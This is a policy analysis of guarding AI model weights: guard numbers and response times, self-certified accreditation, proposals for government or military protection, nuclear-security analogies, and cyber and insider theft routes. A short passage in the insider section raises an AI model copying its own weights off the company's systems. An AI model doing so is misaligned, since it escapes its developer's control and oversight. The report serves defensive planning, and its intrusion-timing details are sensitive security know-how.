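The earlier hypothetical 15-minute break-in shows the difference between the two response times. Suppose the Red Zone begins at the data hall door, which takes the intruder 4 minutes to get through. The rows below have the same barriers but place the first alarm at different points.

| First alarm | Time the thief still needs | 5-minute response | 15-minute response |
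|---|---|---|---|
| He starts to cross the fence | 15 minutes | 10 minutes to spare | Arrives as he escapes |
| He starts on the data hall door | 11 minutes | 6 minutes to spare | 4 minutes late |
| The data hall door opens | 7 minutes | 2 minutes to spare | 8 minutes late |

If the site relies on its door sensors, the case in the last row is the one to plan for. The switches in the SCIF specifications go off when a door opens, so they give no warning while someone is still working on the lock.

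The 15-minute response fails in two of the three cases and at best matches the thief's time in the third. Security in depth is supposed to justify the longer response time by making earlier detection more likely. But a fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify on its own, even if the fence has no sensors to raise an alarm. Such a site could get ten extra minutes to respond, which in the example is enough to decide whether the thief gets away.

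A 5-minute response limit in practice requires a team on site or next door. If it takes 2 minutes to check the alarm and call the responders, they have 3 minutes to travel. At 30 miles an hour they can come from a mile and a half away, with no time left to get through the gate and the mantrap. With a 15-minute limit they could come from six and a half miles away, which might include a town police station.

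### How many guards, and whose

The draft's facility rules and physical controls don't specify how many guards a site should have, whether they carry weapons, or who employs them. Guards appear in the physical controls only as one way of operating the mantrap doors, in a passage that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce from NIST's catalog. This may not mean that Thiergart and colleagues think armed guards are unnecessary, since the draft covers only measures with long lead times and they expect to add many more.

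One round-the-clock post needs 4.2 guards, or about 4.7 if each guard loses six weeks a year to leave, illness and training. A site with one guard at the mantrap, one watching the alarms and four ready to respond has six such posts, which need about 25 guards before allowing for that lost time and 28 or 29 after. At an assumed $120,000 per guard, they would cost the company about $3.4 million a year, less than 2 percent of the cost RAND's source gave for training Gemini Ultra. Pay is unlikely to be the obstacle at a single site, but a developer with copies of its weights at ten sites would pay ten times as much.

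Whether four responders are enough depends partly on who else can come. SCIFs often have help nearby because many are on military bases or in embassy compounds, which the specifications list first among the forms of security in depth. A private data center in the countryside could be built exactly like a SCIF but have no comparable help nearby.

### When a company approves its own site

The draft makes the developer's chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority for a site. The obvious objection is that a company gains little credibility by certifying itself. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance self-certification gives compared with government accreditation, and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed it after the June update.

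Comparing the draft with the original intelligence system strengthens the objection. In that system, the site security manager carries out the rules and a separate accrediting official checks the result. The official approves the design before construction starts, and the manager must report any deviation to the official within three business days. The draft allows the manager to take over the official's role, so he could end up reporting deviations to himself.

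The official also has discretion, which matters more than his ability to follow a checklist. He may accept a substitute for a standard measure if he finds it equally good, and he decides whether the outer layers justify a 15-minute response. In the staffing example, the four response posts require about 19 guards, at a cost of $2.3 million a year. A security officer who decided that the fence was good enough could avoid most of that cost by relying on the police, and he would report to a chief executive who wants the site open and costs kept down.

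Private accreditors may also know less than officials about technical threats, because some of the lists officials use to judge them are classified, including the National Security Agency's list for signal leakage. A company without access to these lists has to guess which methods foreign services are using near its building.

Defenders of self-certification can reasonably reply that a wall's thickness doesn't depend on who certifies it, and that anyone can time the guards' response with an unannounced drill. The specifications already include simple tests, such as walking four steps at a set speed to see whether a motion sensor reacts. Nevo and colleagues didn't require government accreditation for SL5. Waiting for a government scheme could also use up the years that the Task Force wants to save.

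Self-certification therefore seems adequate for starting construction but poor as evidence for anyone outside the company. An independent inspector could provide much of the missing evidence if he sees the plans before the walls are closed up and has the power to refuse approval. He wouldn't have to work for the government, except perhaps to see the classified lists.

### A site with few people inside

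The Red Zones in the SL5 draft have to accommodate researchers and engineers who come and go. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, instead proposes a building that only runs finished models. The building would meet SL5 by strictly separating the system's parts and connecting them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as designed.

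RAND holds that companies can build such sites today with proven technology. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach, but the new design avoids much of the difficulty because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these limits make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody has built such a site yet.

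RAND's summary describes restricted physical access as a constraint on how the site operates and does not mention guards or response times. If "Security Level 5" means the same as it does in RAND's 2024 report, the site would need multiple armed guards at all times.

A related set of slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), gives a better idea of what restricted access might involve. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young set out to protect an AI data center from a hostile state by first removing every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has minimal staff, strict limits on what anyone may bring in, and no networking. It can also tolerate delays and interruptions, so a repair can wait until a trusted crew is available.

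Such a site would probably be easier to guard. If the data hall is normally empty, the motion sensors can stay on and anyone who sets them off is suspect. The guards at the door would have few visitors to search and few badges to check, and a foreign intelligence service would have fewer employees to bribe. None of this would shorten the response time or strengthen the walls, so the site would still need people close enough to respond to an alarm.

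Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, a developer that puts SCIF walls and guards around an ordinary cluster will get less protection than it expects. But a developer that is still training and studying its models can't freeze the software in advance or keep its researchers out. It could move a finished model into a building like RAND's, but it would still need something like a Red Zone for the next model.

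## The case for government or military protection

A company that builds a Red Zone still has to guard it with its own employees or contractors. Those guards would face an OC5 attacker with a thousand specialists, a billion dollars and the backing of a state. Some writers conclude that the sites need state protection, in the form of government guards, government intelligence or something close to a military base. RAND called for help from the national security community in 2024 but did not go that far.

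### What a state has that a company lacks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest version of the claim that government protection is needed in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing the weights of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do) its top priority, it would probably succeed even against a private crash program. The expert thought only something like a government project could get the chance of theft below 10 percent. Aschenbrenner gives no calculation for this figure, so it is weak evidence.

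The most direct argument for government or military protection is that the government has legal powers companies lack. Aschenbrenner points out that it can vet people intensively and threaten leakers with prison. Federal rules allow guards of weapons-grade nuclear material to use deadly force to prevent its theft, while in most states a private guard who shot an unarmed person stealing a hard drive would be committing a crime. The Departments of Defense and Energy may also bring down drones over some of their sites, which a company may not do over its own.

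Governments also know more about how other governments attack. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data center, which they valued at $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator thought that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. But Harris and Harris also say that a few hundred thousand dollars would fix the weakness. A company that has been told about an attack can often pay for the defense itself, and they want the government to brief developers on threats regularly.

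The argument from deterrence is harder to answer with a briefing. RAND's experts gave armed raids low scores partly because the attacker would fear retaliation, and only a state can retaliate. Harris and Harris don't believe anyone can build an impenetrable data center, so they want security good enough that the victim can tell who attacked, which would make the threat of retaliation credible. They also report that the special forces and intelligence people they interviewed repeatedly said ordinary security would fail unless a counterintelligence team was also hunting for and disrupting foreign operations. A company that broke into a foreign ministry's computers to do this would be breaking the law.

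Finally, companies have too little reason to pay for security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Nevo argued that a developer suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its models. If a foreign state hides a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't change. A developer that spends heavily on security will also fall behind rivals that don't. The government also increasingly depends on these sites. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, because an outage at a data center can put vital national functions at risk.

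These reasons make a strong case for government involvement but a weaker one for government guards. Agencies can share intelligence, threaten retaliation and pay for fences without employing the guards. The guards need a link to the state only if they must have the power to use force and arrest people, or if the attacker might bring more force than any company could lawfully resist.

The government's record is also mixed. Aschenbrenner concedes this, and his list of successful espionage operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A former cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the government could build a site to RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5), but that he knew of no ultra-secure project of that size.

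### Who would guard, where and when

The three proposals are often grouped together as calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the US program that built the atomic bomb, but they differ a good deal on how to guard the sites.

| | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Nevo (2025) | Harris and Harris (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who guards | Cleared staff and an on-site response team, at the standard of the most secure military bases | The Department of Defense handles physical security | Professional security services |
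| Powers | Intense vetting, constant monitoring, prison for leaks | Entry only for vetted people who are needed on site | Vetting and surveillance of staff, with offensive operations against adversaries |
| Sites | Training and inference clusters, built in the US | Small inference sites, then full-scale government-owned ones | New sites far from cities, probably under the Department of Energy |
| When | Basic upgrades at once, a government project by 2026 to 2028 | A coordinated effort over two to three years, with full-scale sites after prototypes | Possibly breaking ground within months |

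In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner compares the sites to military bases but doesn't say that soldiers should guard them. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he lists the physical security of the data centers among the things only the government can ultimately provide. He expects an arrangement like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location.

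Aschenbrenner's most expensive demand is that inference clusters get the same protection as training clusters. He expects the inference clusters to be much larger, and he thinks companies will be under great pressure to run automated AI researchers on them. A thief could then steal the most valuable weights from any of these clusters. If Aschenbrenner is right, heavily guarding a single remote site would leave most copies of the weights with ordinary protection.

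Nevo is the only one of the three who clearly gives the job to the military. He would begin with a feasibility study by the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agencies would consider whether any existing government or commercial building could be converted. They would then build small prototypes that could run models but not train large ones, and use them to train staff and test equipment. The prototypes could also take in a model in an emergency if its developer discovered only after training that it needed this level of protection. RAND's later design for a highly secure inference site seems well suited to this stage.

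The full-scale sites would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo also proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that include physical break-ins. This would test the guards more realistically than a drill their employer announces.

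Harris and Harris are the most alarmed of the three but propose the smallest role for uniformed guards. The published version of their report has many redactions, and the unredacted text does not propose stationing soldiers at the site. They think the Department of Energy would probably have to own the project, but most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run it well day to day. Harris and Harris therefore limit the government to supervising the project and closely monitoring its security, its control over the AI and its chain of command.

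Their timetable is the tightest. They were told that even SL4 would take 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. Teams studying whether an existing data center could be converted had tentatively concluded that it could not. Nevo wanted to study that question first, which would take some time but could avoid building an unnecessary new site.

None of the three has published a number of guards or a response time, both of which planners at nuclear sites have had to work out.

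### How the government guards nuclear material

The Department of Energy owns the laboratories and plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons, and contractors run most of them. The department bases its protection of nuclear material on four categories, which depend on the amount and how easily someone could turn it into a bomb. Category I, the highest, includes any assembled weapon and any quantity of pure plutonium metal of two kilograms or more. Many of the department's laboratories hold no Category I material and have fairly ordinary guards. The heaviest forces are at a handful of places, such as the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads.

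For these places the department writes a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers the defenses must defeat. The details are classified, but such a description covers things like the number of attackers, their weapons and whether they have inside help. Planners can then calculate how long the barriers must hold and how many guards they need to win, and test their calculations in mock attacks. RAND's OC5 includes a budget and a headcount for the whole operation, but it doesn't specify whether a site manager should expect two people at the fence or thirty.

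Most of the guards at these sites work for contractors. They have rifles, armored vehicles and limited federal arrest powers, and the sites with the most dangerous material have special response teams. Federal agents protect the material when it travels by road. The nearest precedent for government protection of AI weights therefore resembles the professional security services that Harris and Harris want more than a military garrison. Nevo's plan combines military protection with the model of the national laboratories, which the Department of Defense doesn't normally guard.

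Federal backing doesn't guarantee competent guards. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium and painted slogans on its outer wall. Sensors detected them, but the guards nearby, who were armed and authorized to shoot, arrived late. The guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months.

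Privately owned nuclear power plants use another approach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a design basis threat for them, and the owner has to provide the guards, including at least ten armed responders at all times. The commission then tests the guards with mock attacks. At the earlier figures of 4.7 guards per post and $120,000 per guard, keeping ten responders on duty would take 47 guards and cost about $5.6 million a year, which a developer could easily afford at one site.

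The commission's rules also support the case for government protection. They don't require the owner of a power plant to defend it against an attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. They leave that to the U.S. government. An AI developer worried about OC5 is worried about the same kind of attacker.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The goals of the Department of Energy's guards depend on the material they protect. If intruders could use it to set off a crude nuclear explosion on the spot, the guards must keep them from reaching the material at all, which the department calls denial. Otherwise it may be enough to keep the material from leaving the site, which the department calls containment. If both fail, the guards try to recapture it there or pursue the thieves beyond the site.

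The analogy to nuclear material is weakest on recapture. When police recover stolen plutonium, the thief no longer has it, and an inventory shows how much is still missing. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory of the drives would not reveal the theft.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that guards should contain the weights by acting before a copy leaves the building. Weights are easier to contain than most secrets. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible", partly because nobody can memorize a file of several terabytes or pass it on in conversation.

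Pursuit also has some value. If the thief escapes with one portable drive, making a second complete copy takes him another 26 minutes at the speed assumed earlier. If the police stop him within that time and he had no other way to send the data, they have recovered the only stolen copy. A site shouldn't rely on this, because he could shorten the time by spreading the files over several drives and copying them in parallel. The chance of recovery is still a reason to have a road barrier and a helicopter on call.

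Denial also carries over in part, because a search at the exit won't catch an intruder who came to plant a device.

The history of the atomic bomb also shows the limits of guarding a site. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made in Los Alamos, the secret wartime laboratory in New Mexico. No one carried a bomb out of Los Alamos, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design, and the soldiers at the fence had no reason to stop him. Training methods and other research secrets resemble what Fuchs took. Weights are more like the bomb's plutonium because guards can help protect the place where they are kept, though the resemblance may end once the weights leave the building.

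The most useful thing to borrow from nuclear security may be its practice of grading material by risk. Soldiers or heavily armed contractors would be excessive at every data center, just as they would be at a university reactor. The government could reserve them for models above some level of capability. Grades for model weights would have to change more often than those for plutonium, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. Weights that deserve Category I protection, the strictest nuclear grade, may need very little once an equally capable model is free to download. The guards would stay because the developer would by then have a newer model at the same site.

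### Data centers on federal land

Building on land the government already guards might seem an easy way to get this protection. In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites where private companies could build AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Oak Ridge and Savannah River are old centers of nuclear weapons work.

Companies have been interested in federal land mostly for permits and power. Anthropic asked for the option to build on federal land as well as private land when that would help with permitting. Leasing the land doesn't by itself entitle a tenant to protection by the department's guards, whom it hires to protect its own material and buildings. Each lease or a separate agreement would have to specify whether the guards also respond to a tenant's alarms. Without such terms, a data center would share little of the site's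 security beyond its outer boundary.

Even the boundary may offer less protection than it seems to, because the Idaho site covers about 890 square miles and public highways cross it. Guards who started 20 miles away and drove at 60 miles an hour would take 20 minutes to arrive, while the thief in the hypothetical break-in needed only 15. The host would also have to decide whether its guards should leave the nuclear material at all, since an attacker could stage a raid on the data center to draw them away.

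A tenant could pay for a separate guard team beside its own building. The surrounding land would make the building harder to approach unnoticed, and heavily armed neighbors might come as reinforcements. The agreement would also have to settle whether the team has federal powers. The Department of Energy's guards have their powers because of what they protect, so Congress might have to extend those powers to people who protect a private company's files.

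The government could also use permits to raise security standards on private land. Datta's *Compute in America* proposes "special compute zones", where the government would speed up energy permits for companies that meet AI security standards. Developers badly want faster permits. Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* explains that AI data centers have to run around the clock and that the existing energy system isn't ready for the largest ones. If the government can offer power two years earlier, it could ask companies for a great deal in return, such as hiring ten armed responders of their own and meeting a five-minute response time.

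### Who controls the site

If a developer keeps its best model in a building that the government owns and guards, the government can block the developer's access to it. Officials could use that power to influence what the developer does with the model.

The government may have stronger tools than guarding the sites. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Read literally, the act might let him reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would stay private in name. It is disputed whether he could do this without Congress or the courts. The paper also warns that a centralized project with too little caution and security could itself damage national security.

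Aschenbrenner accepts that state control has drawbacks but thinks private control would be worse. In his view, AGI will lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and superintelligence will be the most powerful military weapon. He would rather have it under elected officials, courts and a military chain of command than under a chief executive. He expects private companies to develop the civilian uses later, as Boeing drew on its experience with bombers to build airliners. Harris and Harris worry about officials as well as executives. They note that a political appointee in charge of such a project could gain more power than any leader in history, and they want checks in place from the start.

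*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps bring about the dangerous rivalry that Aschenbrenner claims only to predict. Soldiers around a data center could have a similar effect, because foreign governments would reasonably infer that the building had military value. Harris and Harris reply that rivals will know anyway, since nobody can hide how much power such a data center uses, and that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke them just as much.

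Much of this dispute is about who should own and direct frontier AI, but a site can have strong guards whoever does. At the power plants, the government writes the threat description and tests the guards while the owner keeps the plant. Nevo similarly leaves open whether companies would adopt the new security tools voluntarily or because the government required it. The objection is strongest against Aschenbrenner's full project and weakest against a federal standard for private guards.

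### Slower work

Developers also fear that government security would slow them down. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt a single company competing with the others, but the country would clearly gain if all of them accepted it, because slightly slower progress is better than having everything stolen.

The argument for tighter security depends on how much it slows American developers, and Aschenbrenner offers 10 percent only as an illustration. Suppose the Americans are 12 months ahead and their rivals advance at the pace the Americans had before the new security rules. With a 10 percent slowdown, the Americans lose 1.2 months of their lead each year and are still 9.6 months ahead after two years. One theft of the newest weights could erase nearly all of that lead in a day. But if security halved their pace, the lead would be gone in two years without any theft.

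Guards would disrupt researchers' lives far less than relocating, vetting and monitoring them would. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recounts that scientists at Los Alamos and their families lived behind fences and had little contact with the outside world. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told the magazine that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota.

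Nevo replied there that SL5 wouldn't require this of a whole company. Most lab work doesn't need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. This is a good answer for his own proposal, but it doesn't help the other two much, because Aschenbrenner wants all research staff to work in a SCIF, and Harris and Harris want to move research to remote sites. Harris and Harris argue that some methods are so valuable and simple that an expert could give them away in a ten-minute conversation. They suspect that many of the best researchers would accept the move because those researchers see the work as a calling. That may be true of some, but no one has tried it.

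Nevo's other reply resembles the SL5 Task Force's plan, which is to prepare now and accept the inconvenience only once a model is important enough. Aschenbrenner expects the delay to be worse if nobody prepares, because the government would then impose everything at once in a crisis.

### One large target, and sites abroad

Keeping the most important models at a few fortified sites makes them easier to guard, but an enemy also knows where to strike. A former Pentagon official made this point about centralized AI sites in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*, citing Iran's bombing of data centers in the Middle East. Harris and Harris expect a superintelligence site to attract sabotage and even military attack, which is one reason they favor building far from inhabited areas, where fewer bystanders would get hurt.

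They reject the obvious remedy of spreading one cluster over several states, because their intelligence sources consider the cables between the campuses too vulnerable. They also argue that if an enemy wrecks the secure site during a race, the developer must either stop or continue somewhere less secure, where the weights are easier to steal. This seems to be a good argument for having a second secure site ready. Guarding it would cost a few million dollars a year, but the building and its chips would cost billions, so the site would probably have to do useful work in the meantime and keep its own copy of the weights.

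Sites abroad are harder for the US government to protect, because American guards can't carry weapons in another country without its consent and the Defense Department has no authority over a commercial data center there. Aschenbrenner proposes building the clusters in the United States. A developer could also keep its most sensitive weights there and serve foreign customers over the network. The added delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't matter for most uses, but a connection to the outside world is a security weakness, and some governments want the models in their own countries.

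Those governments could provide the guards themselves, and some would do it well. But the developer would then be relying on a foreign state to protect files that state might want to copy, and the state's employees would have guns, keys and a reason to be in the building.

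## The case that guarding matters little beside cyber and insider routes

Aschenbrenner, Nevo, and Harris and Harris all expect better-guarded buildings to make model weights much safer. A skeptic can accept everything they say about foreign states and still think the money should be spent elsewhere. The skeptic expects most spies to copy the weights over a network from abroad or get them from someone with authorized access to the building.

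Specialists' priorities give this view some support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the areas where progress would do most for AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. None of the ten areas with the highest scores for importance concerns guards, fences or response times. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it is running, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth.

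Gekker and colleagues don't claim that guards are unimportant. Their list covers AI security in general, including writing safer code, and favors areas that need new work. People already know how to hire guards. Some of the authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

### A theft that costs little to try again

An intelligence service that already has its hacking tools pays little for one more operation. RAND points out that estimates of an attack's cost usually include developing the tools, while a state can spread that cost over many targets. States can also hack on a scale that no country could match by sending burglars abroad. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

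A hacker who fails also loses little beyond some time and perhaps a tool that the defender now recognizes, and he doesn't risk arrest as a burglar does.

Some copying doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models by sending queries through the ordinary customer interface. A rival can also train an imitation on a model's answers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model through queries, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

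Disconnecting the weights from the internet helps less than one might expect. Many classified government networks automatically test whether they are isolated. One expert told RAND that unintended connections on such networks occur about 300 times a year. Many of these networks are presumably in buildings with the guards, walls and cleared staff proposed for AI sites.

The skeptic's argument is weaker where it relies on deniability. RAND notes that if a building is easy to break into, a capable state can anonymously hire local criminals to do it, at almost no risk to itself. Burglary is therefore risky partly because sites have guards. A developer that spent less on guards would make burglary easier to carry out and to deny.

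### People the guards let in

Guards mainly keep out people who lack permission to enter, and an insider has permission. The spies Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes both passed guards on their way to work. Hanssen sold secrets from inside the FBI, and Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

Recruiting an insider may also be easier than it sounds. RAND explains that the recruiter doesn't have to reveal whom he works for or what he wants. He can invent a story to suit the employee. For example, he might tell an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a copy of the weights would help slow it down. The engineer might agree to this even if he would refuse to help a foreign government.

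Guards can do more about impostors than about genuine employees. Thieves posing as overnight janitors got into the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and planted devices that recorded what the staff typed, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Careful identity checks might have stopped them. Colleagues probably have a better chance than guards of catching a genuine employee who steals data. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of the cases.

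Thiergart wants developers to treat their own AI models as a new kind of insider threat. A model that works on the company's systems might try to copy its own weights to a computer elsewhere, which would not require anyone to walk past a guard.

She also estimated informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, though this may be out of date. The SL2 benchmark isn't designed to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer still at that stage would probably gain more from cutting the number of employees who can copy the weights than from hiring ten more guards.

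### What happened in the known cases

RAND counts two leaks of leading models, and neither involved a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave outside researchers access to its Llama model, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Both developers had already given the weights to people outside the company, so more guards at their own data centers would not have prevented either leak.

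The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of files at more than 500, while an expanded indictment in 2025 alleged more than 1,000. The files left over the network, although Thiergart described Ding as walking out of the front door with them.

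Prosecutors said that Ding also took advantage of Google's badge system by letting an intern use his badge, so that he would appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting his own company. A guard who compared faces with badge photos might have noticed. But Ding founded the company in 2023 and the uploads ended that May, so Google had probably lost the files before the intern used the badge.

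In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to 12 months less one day in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

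The outcome helps the skeptic's case. Prosecutors had the thief and his files but couldn't prove that he meant to help a government, and he may not have. A state that recruited such a person could probably deny it fairly easily, and the insider might spend less than a year in prison.

But Ding took information about chips and the software that coordinates them, which is much easier to move than weights. The evidence at his trial concerned more than 2,000 pages. If a page takes up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, and the files of Kimi K3 are almost 8,000 times larger. Uploading files that large to a personal account unnoticed would be much harder.

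Outside hackers have also got into AI companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology, though he didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. RAND describes flaws in Ray, a software framework that many leading AI companies use, which allowed attackers to compromise models and get at sensitive data. Companies can also expose data by mistake, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, the size of 19 copies of a 2-terabyte model. The data included passwords and backups of employees' computers.

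Statistics on ordinary breaches support the same conclusion, but only weakly. As mentioned earlier, almost 12 percent of reported US breaches had a physical element. That is roughly 2,400 cases in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database, which may define "physical" differently from RAND. In slightly over 11 percent of the breaches, an organization accidentally disclosed its own information. US reporting laws mostly cover personal data, such as medical and financial records, which attract different thieves than a frontier model does.

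Public records don't include operations that remain secret. RAND says most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. A burglar who copies a drive and puts it back would also leave the victim with nothing to report. The unknown cases probably include far more hacking than burglary, because states hack far more often, but nobody outside the intelligence services can check.

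The known cases may also understate how much a state could achieve by burglary, because a state has little reason to risk a break-in as long as hacking works.

### Ideas that leave in someone's memory

A thief can steal research methods without moving a large file, and a search at the exit wouldn't reveal a method that an engineer remembers. Thiergart considers these methods much harder to secure than weights, because a valuable one can be a couple of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how methods leak through casual conversations, conference talks and screens that other people can see. The experts in that study rated human routes to such secrets as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

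Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance with language models halved about every eight months because of better methods. At that rate, two years brings three halvings, so a rival using two-year-old methods needs eight times as much computing power to get the same result. The rival could remove most of that disadvantage by stealing the newer methods, without taking the weights.

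Ding's lawyer argued at the trial that what he copied had little value on its own. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, she compared it to a single piece of a puzzle and said that the value came from the billions Google had put into its infrastructure. The jury convicted him, but her argument has some merit, since a method is of little use to a thief without chips and engineers.

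Leaks of ideas limit what guards can achieve, but they are a poor reason to leave weights unguarded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let a developer choose a higher level of protection for its weights than for its ideas. They note that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so guarding the weights protects some of the ideas too. Their two highest levels for protecting ideas include isolated rooms shielded against leaking signals, and someone has to control who enters those rooms.

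### Adding up the routes

Some invented probabilities show when the skeptic is right. Suppose an attacker tries all three routes (cyber, insider and physical), and success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The chance that at least one attempt works is:

**total risk = 1 − (1 − cyber risk) × (1 − insider risk) × (1 − physical risk)**

| Situation | Cyber | Insider | Physical | Total |
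|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak computer and insider security, ordinary guards | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| The same, with the physical risk halved | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the cyber risk halved instead | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The same, with hardly any guards | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Strong computer and insider security, good guards | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| The same, with hardly any guards | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

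For the developer with weak computer security, halving the physical risk lowers the total risk by about one percentage point, while halving the cyber risk lowers it by about 17. If the two improvements cost the same, the developer should pay for the cyber one. But this is a reason only against adding guards, since removing the ordinary guards raises the total risk from 0.67 to 0.83 even at this company.

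Guards matter a great deal for the developer with strong computer and insider security. Without them, its total risk is 0.55, nearly four times what it is with them, and most of its spending on the other defenses is wasted.

The formula assumes that each route succeeds or fails independently, but real routes overlap. A bribed employee can help both a hacker and a burglar, so the two are more likely to succeed together or fail together. The total risk is then lower than the formula gives, though never lower than the risk from the riskiest route.

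The formula also assumes that the attacker tries every route. If he can choose, he will take the weakest one, and his chance of success is the largest of the three numbers. Halving the physical risk at the badly protected company then makes no difference, because he hacks in and his chance stays at 0.5. At the well-protected company, having no guards raises his chance from 0.05 to 0.5. He needs to know which route is weakest, though, and he may avoid it if the consequences of getting caught there would be too severe.

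The numbers support RAND's rule that strength on one route doesn't make up for a gap on another. Under that rule, armed guards don't make up for a developer's careless handling of passwords.

A developer that wants to look secure might make the mistake of hiring guards before it isolates its network. Visitors can see guards, a company can hire them within months, and they barely slow engineers down, while isolating the network makes everyone's work harder. RAND recommends putting mature versions of one security level's measures in place before paying for the next level's. It makes an exception for a developer that must move up several levels in a few years, which may need to start early on the measures that take longest. Under that advice, a developer that still lets engineers copy weights to laptops should stop this before it hires an armed team, but it needn't wait to choose a site that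 such a team could defend.

### What a slow connection does to the comparison

The balance between the routes also depends on how fast data can leave the site. A model of 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, would take this long to send:

| Total outgoing speed | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
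| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | About 20 years |

The last row corresponds to a limit in RAND's SL4 benchmark, under which hardware, such as low-capacity cables, would keep a site's total yearly output below some fraction of the size of the weights. RAND gives 5 percent as an example and says that setting the right figure needs more research. For this model, 5 percent is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second.

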